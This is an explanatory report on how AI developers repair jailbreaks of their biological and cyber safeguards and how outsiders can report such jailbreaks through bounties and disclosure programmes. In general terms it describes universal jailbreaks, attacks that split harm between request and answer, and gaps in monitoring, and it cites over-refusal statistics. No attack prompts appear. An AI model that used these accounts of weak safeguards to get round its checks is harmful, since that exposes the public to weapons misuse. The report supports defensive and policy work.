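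Partial failures can combine into a complete one, as CAISI found when it tested the same product's cybersecurity. Its staff first thought that two software flaws were useless to an attacker because other protections blocked them. They then combined the flaws with an attack on the model itself, and OpenAI reports that the combined attack worked about half the time.

The engineers also have to find the layer that failed. If OpenAI's fast classifier didn't detect the subject, the answer never reached the slower model. If the slower model let the answer through, its written reasoning may show why. The text may also have passed through a part of the product that neither checks, in which case the engineers have to change the product's settings instead of the classifier or the policy.

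After the fix, the engineers run the original attack again, enough times that repeated failure is unlikely to be chance. If the attack used to work 10% of the time, 20 attempts would all fail about 12% of the time even if the fix did nothing. It takes 29 failed attempts to bring that chance below 5%. The engineers then try close variants, using different questions, wording and parts of the product. The person who found the attack should try too, because she may know why it worked and think of variants the engineers would miss.

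The next check is for new over-refusals. When Anthropic retrained a classifier to stop new jailbreaks, the share of difficult but legitimate biology questions that it wrongly flagged rose by 3.6 percentage points. Anthropic attributed this to more blocking of general biology and thought adding harmless examples of advanced biology to the training data would probably help. A developer that tracked only its overall refusal rate would hardly notice such a change. If one conversation in 1,000 were about advanced biology, the overall rate would rise by less than 0.004 percentage points. The engineers therefore need to test the classifier on a separate set of harmless questions close to the forbidden subjects.

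Finally, they add the attack and its variants to the regression tests, which rerun old attacks on each later version. Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic tested its new classifiers on attacks from an earlier bug bounty. These attacks had extracted at least half the detail of an unrestricted model's answers. The new system blocked 98.3% of them, up from 93.1% with the older one, and the test gave the engineers a list of those that still worked.

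### How fast each fix is, and how it fails

If a monitor misclassifies harmful text, the developer will usually retrain it. Anthropic has a language model write many variations on a reported jailbreak and trains a new classifier on them. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic's report on the safeguards introduced with Claude Opus 4, says that creating the classifier takes 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it takes one to two hours, although deploying it could take days. The main drawback is more false alarms. Retraining also works less well against attacks unlike those in the training data. The report describes a substantial fall in the success of similar attacks and a smaller fall for unfamiliar ones.

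Developers can also retrain the model itself to refuse more reliably. OpenAI put more work into the model's own refusals for Astra. *Path to Astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests on the company's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But retraining may also change how a model responds to unrelated requests, so the developer has to repeat many of its other tests. Retraining is therefore a poor choice in the last days before a launch.

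A policy change is the right fix when the monitor applied the rules correctly but they had a gap. Engineers can write a new rule in an afternoon, and a monitor that is given the policy with each conversation can apply it immediately. Agreeing on the rule may take much longer. OpenAI acknowledges that experts do not fully agree about dual-use technologies and that its policy sometimes conflicts with their assessments. For ChatGPT Agent, it erred on the side of blocking. A rule broad enough to cover a newly discovered danger will probably also cover some ordinary research, while a narrow rule may miss another route to the same harm.

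Configuration problems are often the quickest to fix. AISI found settings in OpenAI's products that let harmful material enter or leave without triggering moderation, and OpenAI changed them. Within one business day, OpenAI also fixed the two security flaws CAISI found, which were unrelated to CBRN misuse. Configuration fixes take little work, and legitimate users may not notice them. However, the same mistake can return when the developer adds a feature or offers the model through another service, so the regression tests have to cover every route into the product.

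Banning accounts can also be fast, but other people can still use the same attack. OpenAI tested its enforcement by sending two days of red-team traffic through its usual review. The system queued every active red-teamer for human review, and staff banned their accounts. This is good evidence that the company would notice someone who attacked the product persistently, but it does not show how often the system would flag an innocent virologist, or whether it would catch someone who copied a finished jailbreak and used it sparingly.

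Banning a user is also a drastic response when the evidence of misuse is uncertain. OpenAI trained Astra with a second, stricter boundary for biology, which the company can switch on in high-risk situations to restrict a wider range of dual-use help. OpenAI reports that 97.7% of Astra's responses were safe in tests with this boundary. A researcher wrongly suspected of misuse would lose some help but could keep using the model. The stricter boundary doesn't protect against an attacker who raises no suspicion.

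Delaying the release or limiting who gets the model is the slowest and most expensive choice. Legitimate users have to wait or go without, and the developer loses income. A delay improves safety only if the developer uses the time to repair and retest. OpenAI compromised on GPT-5.6's cyber abilities. It launched Sol with safeguards that blocked roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on earlier models, and it let ChatGPT and Codex users whose requests were blocked retry them on a less capable model. OpenAI planned to reduce the effect on legitimate users after the launch.

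### ChatGPT Agent, May to July 2025

The best-documented series of repairs to biological safeguards took place before OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent in July 2025. VentureBeat's *OpenAI's red team plan* reports that 16 researchers with doctorates relevant to biosafety submitted 110 attack attempts, 16 of which exceeded OpenAI's internal risk thresholds.

OpenAI's system card confirms the 16 researchers and the 16 submissions above the threshold, but it puts the total at 179 submissions. The researchers considered 110 of these unsafe and the other 69 safe but worth a closer look, including 25 over-refusals. The 16 came from all 179 submissions, so about 9% exceeded the threshold, not the 15% that the press figures imply.

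OpenAI changed its moderation or the product in response to some of the 16 and decided on review that the others contained only material its policy allowed. It does not say how many fell into each group. Deciding that an answer was allowed closes the case without changing the system, which is reasonable if the grading was too strict. But OpenAI based the grading criteria on its own threat model, so if an answer scores as dangerous under those criteria and the policy still allows it, either the criteria or the policy needs correcting.

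AISI began testing the safeguards in May, using an older model, o3, and an earlier version of the safeguards. Over four rounds of attack and repair, it found seven universal attacks that OpenAI could later reproduce on early versions of ChatGPT Agent. Because the attacks worked on both systems, the weaknesses were probably in safeguards the two shared, which OpenAI could repair before finishing the new product. AISI had access that ordinary attackers lack, so the seven attacks do not show how many an outsider would have found.

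OpenAI patched all seven attacks. Its account of the collaboration describes the kinds of repair but does not say which repair addressed which attack. By the release of GPT-5 in August, AISI had sent more than a dozen detailed reports, which led to product changes, fixes to how the system enforced its policy, and further training for the classifiers. The two teams met about once a week, and OpenAI built special configurations for AISI to test particular weaknesses. OpenAI gives dates for the collaboration as a whole but not for each repair. Even if the work started on 1 May, four rounds before mid-July would leave less than three weeks on average for each round of attack and repair.

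The retesting was less complete than the repairs. When OpenAI published the system card, it still planned to give AISI the updated system for further testing. It had run its own tests, including one that gave the monitor a mix of borderline cases and jailbreaks that an earlier version had missed. The monitor caught 83.8% of the restricted content in this deliberately difficult set, and about a third of the content it flagged was allowed. These figures are for the monitor alone, and an attack would also have to get past the model's refusals.

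*ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that it was unclear how hard it would be to find new vulnerabilities after OpenAI had fixed the reported ones. The objection was fair at launch, because seven fixes reveal little about how long it would take to find an eighth attack. In September, OpenAI reported that AISI considered the full moderation system to have become substantially stronger, which is consistent with the many flags that AISI's later universal attacks raised. This is better evidence than the number of patches, although neither organisation reported how many hours it took to find an attack before and after the fixes.

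The first residual risk OpenAI listed was that someone would discover an unknown universal jailbreak after release. The company judged this risk acceptable because such a jailbreak would be hard to find, attackers might lose their accounts, and its bug bounty and repair team could deal with any that became public. OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) opened on 17 July, after the agent was deployed, so the search for universal jailbreaks continued on the live product.

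The record also listed four narrower risks. The policy might set its limits in the wrong place, an approved research organisation might misuse its looser access, and harmful text might appear briefly in the display of the agent's work even when the final answer was blocked. A user might also collect dangerous information a little at a time. OpenAI thought this last risk was low because novices had gained little in an experiment.

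The evidence for that judgement was weak. In the experiment, people without a biosafety background took hour-long quizzes about two dangerous biological agents, with and without ChatGPT Agent. Average scores were 50.5% with ChatGPT Agent and 44.7% without it on one quiz, and 36.9% and 37.8% on the other. OpenAI had designed the study to detect only a large effect, so it could have missed a moderate one. More importantly, OpenAI assumed in its own threat model that an attacker would question the system for weeks or months, and an hour-long quiz is a poor measure of what someone could piece together in that time.

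### Blocking one attack or closing a class

Engineers can block the specific attack a tester reported, or they can fix the weakness that made it possible. For example, if harmful text could leave a product through an unmonitored route, engineers could block the phrases the tester used, but the next attacker would use different ones. Monitoring everything on that route would also stop other attacks that depended on the gap. Fixing the weakness is usually harder because engineers have to understand why the attack worked.

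Developers can retrain a classifier on variations of known attacks to try to block the whole class without fully explaining the weakness the attacks exploit. Anthropic tested this method on about 16,000 prompts from its earlier red teaming. It split them by date, generated variations on the older half and trained a classifier on those variations. The share of successful attacks in the newer half fell from 11% to 0.53%.

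Splitting the prompts by date made this a better test than a random split, which would have put near-copies of the same attack in both halves. But the people who wrote the newer prompts were attacking the old system and could not adapt to the retrained classifier, so the result shows only that retraining stops attacks already written. Anthropic warned that some future methods would probably get around such repairs entirely and require a different kind of protection.

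AISI and CAISI tested several versions of Anthropic's classifiers before the company deployed them on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, according to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*. CyberScoop reports that this testing uncovered a new universal jailbreak so severe that Anthropic restructured its whole safeguard architecture instead of patching the flaw. The exchange classifier is an example of this kind of structural change because it dealt with the whole class of attacks that split the harm between request and answer.

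A developer can check how much a repair has fixed with three tests. It can replay the original attack, try systematic variations on it, and have people or software not involved in the repair search for new attacks. If the replay fails but the variations still work, the repair has blocked only one attack. If the variations fail too, the repair has probably closed at least part of a class of attacks. The new search can reveal other classes that remain open.

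### GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI ran an automated search for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, released in July 2026. The search used over 700,000 hours of computing on A100 graphics chips or their equivalent, and was far larger than one team could do by hand.

OpenAI's published before-and-after results for this search cover cyber tasks, not biology. With blocking switched off, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 83.0% of the tasks in a cybersecurity benchmark with the best universal jailbreak OpenAI found and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak barely reduced the model's skill. With the safeguards on, the jailbreak succeeded on 10.0% of tasks at first and on none after further repairs. OpenAI presents the final result as applying only to this jailbreak.

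AISI kept finding universal cyber jailbreaks in each round of testing as OpenAI repaired the system, including some that let the model carry out long tasks such as finding software vulnerabilities and developing exploits for them. By launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and mitigate each reported jailbreak, but AISI expected that more testing would reveal similar ones.

The biological results come mostly from fixed tests rather than repeated attack and repair. OpenAI's monitor caught 94.8% of high-risk biology cases by combining two checks. Checking prompts caught 87.7%, and checking answers caught 89.7%. If both checks ran on the same cases and their mistakes were independent, together they would miss only about 1.3% (0.123 × 0.103). They missed 5.2%, about four times as many, which suggests that many of the cases that got past one check also got past the other. Engineers looking for a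 class of failures to fix could start with those cases.

The model's own refusals, which OpenAI tested without the monitors, show how repairs can shift the balance between safety and usefulness from one version to the next:

| Biology test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe response to the most severe requests | 95.8% | 94.3% | 99.8% |
| Safe response to dual-use requests | 92.6% | 91.1% | 97.0% |
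| Harmless requests not needlessly refused | 91.7% | 98.9% | 97.8% |

After GPT-5.6 Sol's small loss of safety, OpenAI strengthened the training for Astra, and unsafe responses to the most severe requests fell from 5.7% to 0.2%. The share of harmless requests that the model refused rose from 1.1% to 2.2%. OpenAI describes this change as slight, which is true in percentage points, but the rate doubled. The trade-off is probably good for the public version, though biologists who use the model all day may disagree.

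OpenAI replayed jailbreaks from earlier testing periods against Astra and found no material regressions. Cyber jailbreaks that testers had reported before no longer produced working exploits on OpenAI's benchmark, and neither did systematic variations on known attacks. A search for new techniques found further cyber jailbreaks that the regression tests had not revealed. OpenAI added protections against them and was still testing those protections when it published the card in September.

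Half the prompts in OpenAI's fixed jailbreak tests came from an attacker model that OpenAI had held out of training, but the published scores combine these prompts with the rest. Astra resisted 97.3% of the high-risk biology attacks overall, so it must have resisted at least 94.6% of those from the held-out attacker, even if it resisted all the others. For cyber attacks, the overall score was 91.5%, so the minimum is 83%. Astra's robustness therefore extended well beyond the attackers that OpenAI had trained against, at least for attacks written to beat earlier models.

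OpenAI also kept the attackers that adjust to the model's replies out of training, and describes them as quite different from the ones it trained on. Astra again did better than earlier models. These attackers are a harder test of a repair than stored prompts, because they can search for a way around whatever the engineers have changed. But OpenAI built both sets of attackers, so they may share assumptions that an outsider's attackers would not.

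### Repairing against a launch date

In 2025, Anthropic estimated that it could adjust its classifiers within one to ten days in many cases, but that a new defence or a change of architecture would take weeks or months. If a tester reports a universal jailbreak ten days before a fixed launch, the engineers have time to retrain a classifier but not to redesign the system. They will probably block the attack and its close variants and release the model with the underlying weakness still there.

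The last findings also get the least retesting. Four private organisations began attacking GPT-5.6 on 3 June and continued for more than a month, and OpenAI dated its system card 9 July. OpenAI says it mitigated all their findings before launch. It had less than a week to reproduce any attacks found at the end, repair the safeguards, try variants and check for over-refusals. A developer can leave more time for retests by ending the search earlier, but it will then miss whatever the testers would have found in that time.

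Sometimes no independent tester can verify the final fix. In its cyber tests of GPT-5.5, AISI took six hours to develop a jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI provided. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI could not verify how well the final safeguards worked because of a configuration problem in the deployed version.

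Developers can launch sooner if they trust themselves to repair the system quickly afterwards. Anthropic expected in 2025 that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks would be available on no more than one day in every five to ten. The share of days depends on how often such jailbreaks appear and how long each one lasts. If every repair took five days, a new jailbreak every 25 days would reach the upper limit of one day in five. Anthropic's expectation covers only publicly known jailbreaks. A private one could last much longer because the company would not know to fix it.

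A developer that cannot redesign its safeguards in time and does not want to delay release can also launch with a temporary block on the whole class of requests, as Anthropic did with Fable 5's first biology classifier. Engineers can build such a block quickly because they do not have to separate dangerous requests from similar harmless ones. Until they do, the block will also stop harmless requests from legitimate researchers, so the developer should set a date for replacing it and rerun the old attacks on the replacement.

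## Reporting a jailbreak from outside the company

A developer can fix only the jailbreaks it knows about, and some of the people who find them have no contract with it. Suppose a graduate student who tests chatbots in her spare time gets one to answer questions about chemical weapons. She has probably broken the terms of use, and her method could do harm if she posted it. She needs to reach someone at the company who can fix the weakness, and perhaps to warn other companies whose models share it.

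Someone outside the company who finds an ordinary software flaw can look for a vulnerability disclosure programme, in which the company accepts outsiders' reports and usually promises not to sue people who follow its rules. A bug bounty also pays the finder. Many AI companies have one or the other, but designed them for problems such as a bug that exposes other people's accounts, and often exclude jailbreaks.

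### What each company offers

OpenAI and Anthropic are the only frontier developers with concrete routes for reporting jailbreaks, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*. Rich Barton-Cooper is a research manager at MATS, which trains AI safety researchers, and Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI. They report that Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from whatever vulnerability programmes they have. That leaves the student with these options:

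| Route | Who may use it | What it covers | Reward | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's biology bounty | Accepted applicants | Universal jailbreaks that pass a set biology challenge | $50,000 | Non-disclosure agreement |
| Anthropic's model safety bounty | Accepted applicants | Universal jailbreaks that answer set biology questions in detail | Up to $35,000 | Non-disclosure agreement, even after a fix |
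| Email to Anthropic | Anyone | Any jailbreak | None promised | No agreement to sign |
| Google's in-product feedback | Any user | A single response | None | No agreement to sign |
| Email to SpaceXAI | Anyone | "Model issues" | None promised | No agreement to sign |
| Meta | No route for jailbreaks | – | – | – |

OpenAI's terms have changed quickly. Its *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), which opened in April, required participants to find one prompt that got answers to all five biology questions from a clean chat without triggering moderation. Only GPT-5.5 in the Codex desktop app was in scope, and the first person to succeed would receive $25,000. In July OpenAI (2026) made the programme permanent, doubled the reward and added GPT-5.6. It said the programme would cover later frontier models, but that it would tell its researchers about changes in scope. An outsider therefore cannot tell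 from the announcement whether a jailbreak of GPT-6 Astra would qualify.

OpenAI also has a public Safety Bug Bounty for problems such as hijacked AI agents. OpenAI (2026) launched it in March with jailbreaks out of scope, but allowed case-by-case exceptions for flaws that lead directly to user harm and have a specific fix. A CBRN jailbreak might qualify, but the student would find out only after submitting it.

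Under Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), accepted participants get the test questions and free access to a copy of the company's latest model with its live classifiers. Anthropic pays on a sliding scale for detail and accuracy, using an internal rubric and its "sole criteria and discretion". If the student's jailbreak got answers to four of OpenAI's five questions, OpenAI would decide what to give her. Neither company mentions an appeal.

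The rewards are large but uncertain. If a researcher worked for 50 hours, as those who completed Anthropic's public challenge did, for a one-in-ten chance of $35,000, she would earn $70 an hour on average, but nine times out of ten she would earn nothing.

Both bounties have also narrowed since 2025, and their 2026 terms mention only biology. The challenge that OpenAI (2025) set for GPT-5 had ten questions on biology and chemistry, and in May 2025 Anthropic (2025) was looking for universal jailbreaks on CBRN topics generally. A truly universal jailbreak would probably work on biology too, so the student could still enter it. If hers worked only on chemical, radiological or nuclear questions, she would have no paid route for reporting it to any of the five companies.

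She could still email Anthropic. In the public bounty policy it posted in May 2026, the company excludes jailbreaks from rewards but asks people to send them in with enough detail to replicate. It makes the same request in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, last updated in February 2025, but gives a different address. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that a researcher outside the bounties has nowhere safe to report a CBRN jailbreak directly to developers. That is an overstatement in Anthropic's case, although an inbox is a much weaker arrangement than a programme with a reward and a published process.

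Google offers less. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the feedback tools in its products and found that a user can mark a response as unsafe or report it as illegal. Neither tool has a place to describe how the user got the response, and Google does not promise to act. In FAR.AI's July comparison, testers found universal jailbreaks on the Google and SpaceXAI models but none on the two models from the companies that pay for such reports. Four models are too few to show that bounties made the difference, and companies that invest in safeguards are probably more likely to set up bounties. Among these four models, outsiders have the fewest ways to report jailbreaks on the two where jailbreaks are easiest to find.

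### The wider industry

Reporting channels are also missing at many smaller companies. In *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) searched for the disclosure policies of 264 companies from product lists compiled by the research firm Gartner. They found no reporting channel at 96 companies (36%), and only 48 of the 264 (18%) explicitly mentioned AI-related risks. Companies that build models did better, with 8% lacking a channel and 48% mentioning AI.

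The companies that did address AI put jailbreaks in scope only 27% of the time, compared with 71% for prompt injection, in which text from a third party hijacks someone else's model, and 90% for attacks that copy a model. Companies seem more willing to receive reports of attacks on themselves or their customers than of harmful answers to a user who asked for them. Yet Piao and colleagues found that most of the incidents involving these companies in a public database of AI incidents concerned content safety.

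The survey dates from September 2025, before several of the current programmes began, and it covers many companies that matter little for CBRN misuse. If a company sells a data-analysis tool built on another developer's model, a report that the tool answers questions about weapons should usually go to that developer. The 36% is therefore a poor measure of how many dangerous jailbreaks go unreported. It does show that AI companies cannot rely on established industry practice to fill gaps in their own policies.

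### A report that drew an automated reply

In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, at the address its bounty programme gives for problems with its models. He attached screenshots of several harmful responses, including redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on building a highly destructive chemical weapon. When he and Gleave published their article ten months later, he had received only an automated reply.

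Barton-Cooper and Gleave are parties to this dispute. Barton-Cooper sent the report, Gleave runs an organisation that tests models for many developers, and both are campaigning for new rules. They do not say whether a chemist checked the instructions, and the redactions might have made the report harder for xAI to assess. xAI may also have fixed the weakness without telling Barton-Cooper.

Even so, a person should have replied to a serious claim about chemical weapons, if only to ask for the unredacted answers. Without that reply, Barton-Cooper could not know whether the jailbreak still worked, so he could not judge whether it was safe to discuss.

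Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that companies may have a legal reason to stay silent. Legal scholars warned in 2024 that if a developer documents a risk, people harmed later could use the record to argue that the developer was negligent. This is plausible, but the article gives no evidence that it explains xAI's silence, and having too few staff to answer reports would produce the same result.

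Knowing people at a developer helps a researcher get heard, but the developer alone decides when to update its safeguards and does not guarantee to act on a finding. Gleave, who knows people at several developers, says that they listen to FAR.AI's findings but dispute how serious they are. The student would be unlikely to get even a discussion of severity.

### The dispute over non-disclosure agreements

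Developers have a good reason to keep CBRN jailbreaks confidential. Exploiting a published software flaw often takes some skill, but a working jailbreak may only need to be copied into a chat. Some dangerous people would probably try published jailbreaks, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave themselves cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking. Bounty participants also see test questions and may learn details of the classifiers, which would help other attackers.

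The reason for keeping a jailbreak secret is weaker once the company has fixed it. Customers may take months to install a software patch, but a developer that runs its own model can protect all its users at once. Close variants may still work after the fix, however, so publishing the original prompt could lead attackers to them. A researcher could avoid most of that danger by describing the jailbreak only in general terms.

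The current agreements bar participants from disclosing jailbreaks without permission. Participants in Anthropic's bounty may reveal that the programme exists and that they are in it. They need the company's express consent to disclose any jailbreak, including one it has resolved, but Anthropic may publish whatever they submit. OpenAI's April terms placed all prompts, completions, findings and communications under the agreement. Neither company gives an end date for the restriction.

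An indefinite ban does the most damage when a jailbreak works on several companies' models. Suppose the student joins Anthropic's bounty, finds a jailbreak, and suspects that it would also work on Gemini and Grok. In its general disclosure policy, Anthropic encourages people to report a shared vulnerability to every affected company and promises never to restrict such reports. But that policy is mainly about software flaws, and she has signed a stricter agreement for the bounty. Barton-Cooper and Gleave call this situation legally ambiguous. Anthropic could remove the ambiguity by adding its general promise to the bounty's terms.

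The same restriction covers governments, so the student could not tell AISI or CAISI about the jailbreak without consent, although both institutes already test Anthropic's safeguards. The company could tell them itself, and it could warn OpenAI and Google DeepMind through an information-sharing agreement that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has arranged among its members. But passing on a jailbreak reveals the company's own failure, so it has a reason to delay or to play down the finding.

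Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose narrower agreements. Full prompts and harmful answers would stay confidential, but researchers could describe their work in general terms after a fix or an agreed period, which in software has usually been a few months. They could also notify governments and other affected developers. This would remove most of the danger of a leak, but each additional recipient could still leak the jailbreak. Telling a company whose model has the same weakness seems worth the extra risk, since an attacker may find it there anyway.

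The agreements may also put off skilled people. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, has asked why anyone would sign one just to tell an organisation what is wrong with it. Users of the forum Hacker News raised similar objections to the GPT-5.5 bounty, and one wrote that the work was in their area but the agreement was a lot to ask. These few comments don't show how many capable researchers stay away. Those who do can only keep quiet, try a reporting inbox, or publish.

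### Whether a jailbreak is a bug

Google says it leaves jailbreaks out of its bounty because fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", which makes a disclosure programme the wrong tool. Bug bounties work best when each report leads to a separate repair. If a hundred people find different wordings that exploit one weakness in a model's training, a company could pay them all and still have the weakness. OpenAI's public bounty reflects similar thinking, since it makes exceptions only for flaws with a specific fix.

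Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Anthropic's experience retraining its classifiers partly supports this, although the company expects some attacks to require a slower redesign.

Google is therefore right that some jailbreaks have no quick fix, but this is a poor reason not to collect them. Engineers need examples to find out which weaknesses matter most, however long the repairs take. A company that worries about paying repeatedly for one flaw can pay only the first reporter, as Anthropic does in its bounty for software flaws. It could also accept reports without paying.

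### Legal exposure and safe harbours

The student may hesitate to report because she would have to admit what she did. Developers forbid people to use their models for weapons, and she probably broke that rule when she found the jailbreak. The company could close her account or even take legal action. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) argued that companies discourage safety research by implicitly threatening to ban independent researchers who expose flaws. In a talk, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, Longpre said that researchers also worry about their chances of getting a job at these companies.

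A safe harbour is a promise not to punish research done in good faith. In a 2024 study of seven leading developers, summarised by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), researchers found that none gave outside researchers comprehensive protection. They proposed that companies voluntarily commit to safe harbours for adversarial testing. Companies have rewritten many of their policies since 2024.

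In January 2026, HackerOne, which runs Anthropic's bounties, published the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard text that companies can adopt (HackerOne, 2026). A company that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith testing of its AI systems as authorised, which removes the main ground for legal action. The text extends an approach that HackerOne already used for software. CyberScoop reports that the safe harbor also builds on a US Justice Department policy that gives security researchers more legal freedom, and that HackerOne had pressed the department to clarify how the policy applies to AI.

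The department's policy concerns prosecutors, and a company's promise covers only that company's actions, so the student would want both. She would also want the company to promise explicitly not to ban her account. Longpre says that researchers at many companies have lost access, so a ban is a more immediate worry than a lawsuit.

Safe harbours are fairly common in written policies, but they may not cover jailbreaks. Piao and colleagues found them in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI and 18% of the others. Anthropic promises not to sue over research that follows its disclosure policy, but that policy excludes adversarial testing of its models. Anthropic also invites people to email it jailbreaks, and someone who does so cannot be sure that the promise applies to her. OpenAI was clearer in 2024, when it promised safe harbour on its bounty page for research on model issues that followed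 its rules, although it rarely paid for such work.

Rules written for software also work badly for CBRN research. Anthropic asks researchers not to exploit a flaw more than is needed to prove it exists. One harmful answer proves that a jailbreak exists, but the student would need many to prove that it was universal. Each would break the terms again and leave more dangerous text on her laptop. A company could avoid this by asking only for the method and one example, and running the other questions itself.

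A safe harbour cannot override the law. Anthropic requires researchers to obey all applicable laws, and export controls can restrict sharing some technical information even when the sender means well. If the student emailed a full set of answers about a weapon to a colleague for a second opinion, the developer's promise would not protect her.

### What the British agencies recommend

In September 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and AI Security Institute (AISI) considered how far software disclosure methods could help with AI safeguards. Their joint work, which AISI presents in *From bugs to bypasses*, covers bounty programmes and disclosure programmes for people who get past safeguards. Rowe notes in *Disclosure advice for AI system developers* that the work drew on the NCSC's research and on AISI's experience of evaluating safeguards and judging a public red-teaming contest.

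The agencies welcomed the bounties at OpenAI and Anthropic and set out several principles, summarised in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*. A programme should have a clear scope, so that participants know what counts as success. The developer should review its own safeguards and deal with the weaknesses it finds before inviting outsiders. Reports should be easy to track and reproduce, for example through unique identifiers and tools for copying and sharing a conversation.

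OpenAI's April challenge met the first principle well, because a prompt succeeded only if it got answers to all five questions. Anthropic's scope is less clear, since participants cannot see the rubric that decides how much detail is enough. Reports sent to an email address are hard to track. With case numbers, reporters could at least ask what had happened to their reports, and companies could count the reports they had left unanswered.

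The agencies also warned developers not to start too early. A company needs mature security management and a working disclosure process first, or it may mishandle the reports it receives. It might, for example, pass dangerous answers about weapons to staff who have no need to see them. Sorting reports also takes expert time. If an open programme received 1,000 reports, 10 of them described serious CBRN jailbreaks, and a specialist spent an hour on each report, the company would use 100 hours of scarce specialist time for every serious case. It could reduce this sharply by having software replay each jailbreak first and sending specialists only the ones that worked.

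The NCSC and AISI raised the hardest questions without answering them: how public such programmes should be, how companies could cooperate on attacks that work across several models, and how to judge severity without knowing where a model is in use. Their principles are therefore more useful to a company designing a programme than to the student deciding whether to sign an agreement.

### Open for cyber, closed for biology

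Anthropic already runs an open reporting programme, but only for cyber jailbreaks. According to CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5 after a US government order that followed reports of a cyber jailbreak, and launched the programme when it restored access. Anyone can submit a cyber jailbreak of Fable 5 without signing a non-disclosure agreement. Researchers may publish once they have coordinated the timing with Anthropic, and may report the same jailbreak to other companies. Anthropic doesn't pay for these reports.

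At the same time, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity framework, which it had developed with partners in its Glasswing cybersecurity project. It scores a jailbreak on four points:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available.
- Breadth is how many different offensive tasks it works on.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill with language models someone needs to turn it into a working attack.
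- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique.

The scores add up to a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is CJS-0 regardless of its other scores. Anthropic may raise the level if the scores understate the danger, for instance because no quick fix exists, but it may not lower it.

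Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw before then would have given attackers a new capability, but it would give them nothing new now because, according to SecurityBrief UK, scanners and existing models can already find it.

A published framework would help an outsider dispute a grade. The student could say that her jailbreak deserved a higher score for breadth and point to the tasks where it had worked. But Anthropic would still do the scoring, and the framework has no outside judge. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would add an independent expert to hear appeals, and would require a company's leadership to sign off whenever the company overruled that expert.

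Much of the framework could carry over to CBRN jailbreaks, but capability gain would be hard to score because graders cannot test a weapons protocol the way they can test an exploit. Adding up the scores could also understate the severity of a narrow jailbreak that gave an expert the one answer they were missing, so graders would have to use their power to raise the severity level. A jailbreak scores zero for discoverability if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential but gets the full score once it is public, so publication can raise the official severity of the same technique. This gives companies an argument for secrecy.

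Barton-Cooper and Gleave think Anthropic opened its cyber programme and kept its biology programme closed because of outside pressure, not the severity of the risk. The cyber programme opened after the government intervened, which supports their view. But the difference in hazard also partly justifies the choice. A biological attack could kill far more people than most cyberattacks, and nobody can reverse it. Biology questions can be sensitive in themselves, and an open programme would encourage more people to collect dangerous answers to prove that a jailbreak works.

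The usual case for openness in cybersecurity applies only partly to jailbreaks. Publishing a software flaw lets thousands of organisations protect themselves by updating the software, but only the developers of the affected models can fix a published jailbreak. Other researchers may still learn from it. The same is true whether the jailbreak produces computer exploits or laboratory protocols, so this argument supports publishing cyber jailbreaks no more than biological ones.

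The greater hazard of CBRN jailbreaks justifies stricter limits on what researchers publish, but not on who may report. A company has more reason to want a stranger's report of a jailbreak involving biological weapons than one of a minor software exploit, and it can accept the report without letting the stranger publish the prompt. Anthropic's inbox works this way in principle. To make it dependable, the company would need to promise people who report jailbreaks an acknowledgement and legal protection, and say explicitly that they may warn other affected developers.

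Separate rules for cyber and biology also become awkward when one jailbreak works on both. A researcher might find a jailbreak while testing Fable 5's cyber safeguards, report it through the open programme, and agree a publication date with Anthropic. If it also unlocked answers about biology, a bounty participant who had reported the same jailbreak would still need Anthropic's consent to discuss it, even after the first researcher had published. Anthropic would therefore have to check whether the jailbreak works on its biological safeguards before agreeing to publication in the open programme.

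## When to publish and whom to warn

A security researcher who finds a flaw in ordinary software usually reports it privately, gives the company time to fix it, and then publishes. Researchers call this coordinated disclosure, and the agreed period of confidentiality is the disclosure window. Most proposals for handling jailbreaks start from this process, although some of its assumptions fail when a model can help someone make a weapon.

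### How disclosure works for software

Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives companies 90 days to fix a flaw and publishes the details at the deadline if they haven't (Google Project Zero, 2019). If a company fixes the flaw in time, the team publishes 30 days after the fix, which gives users time to install the update. A flaw fixed on day 20 therefore becomes public on day 50, and one fixed on day 80 becomes public on day 110.

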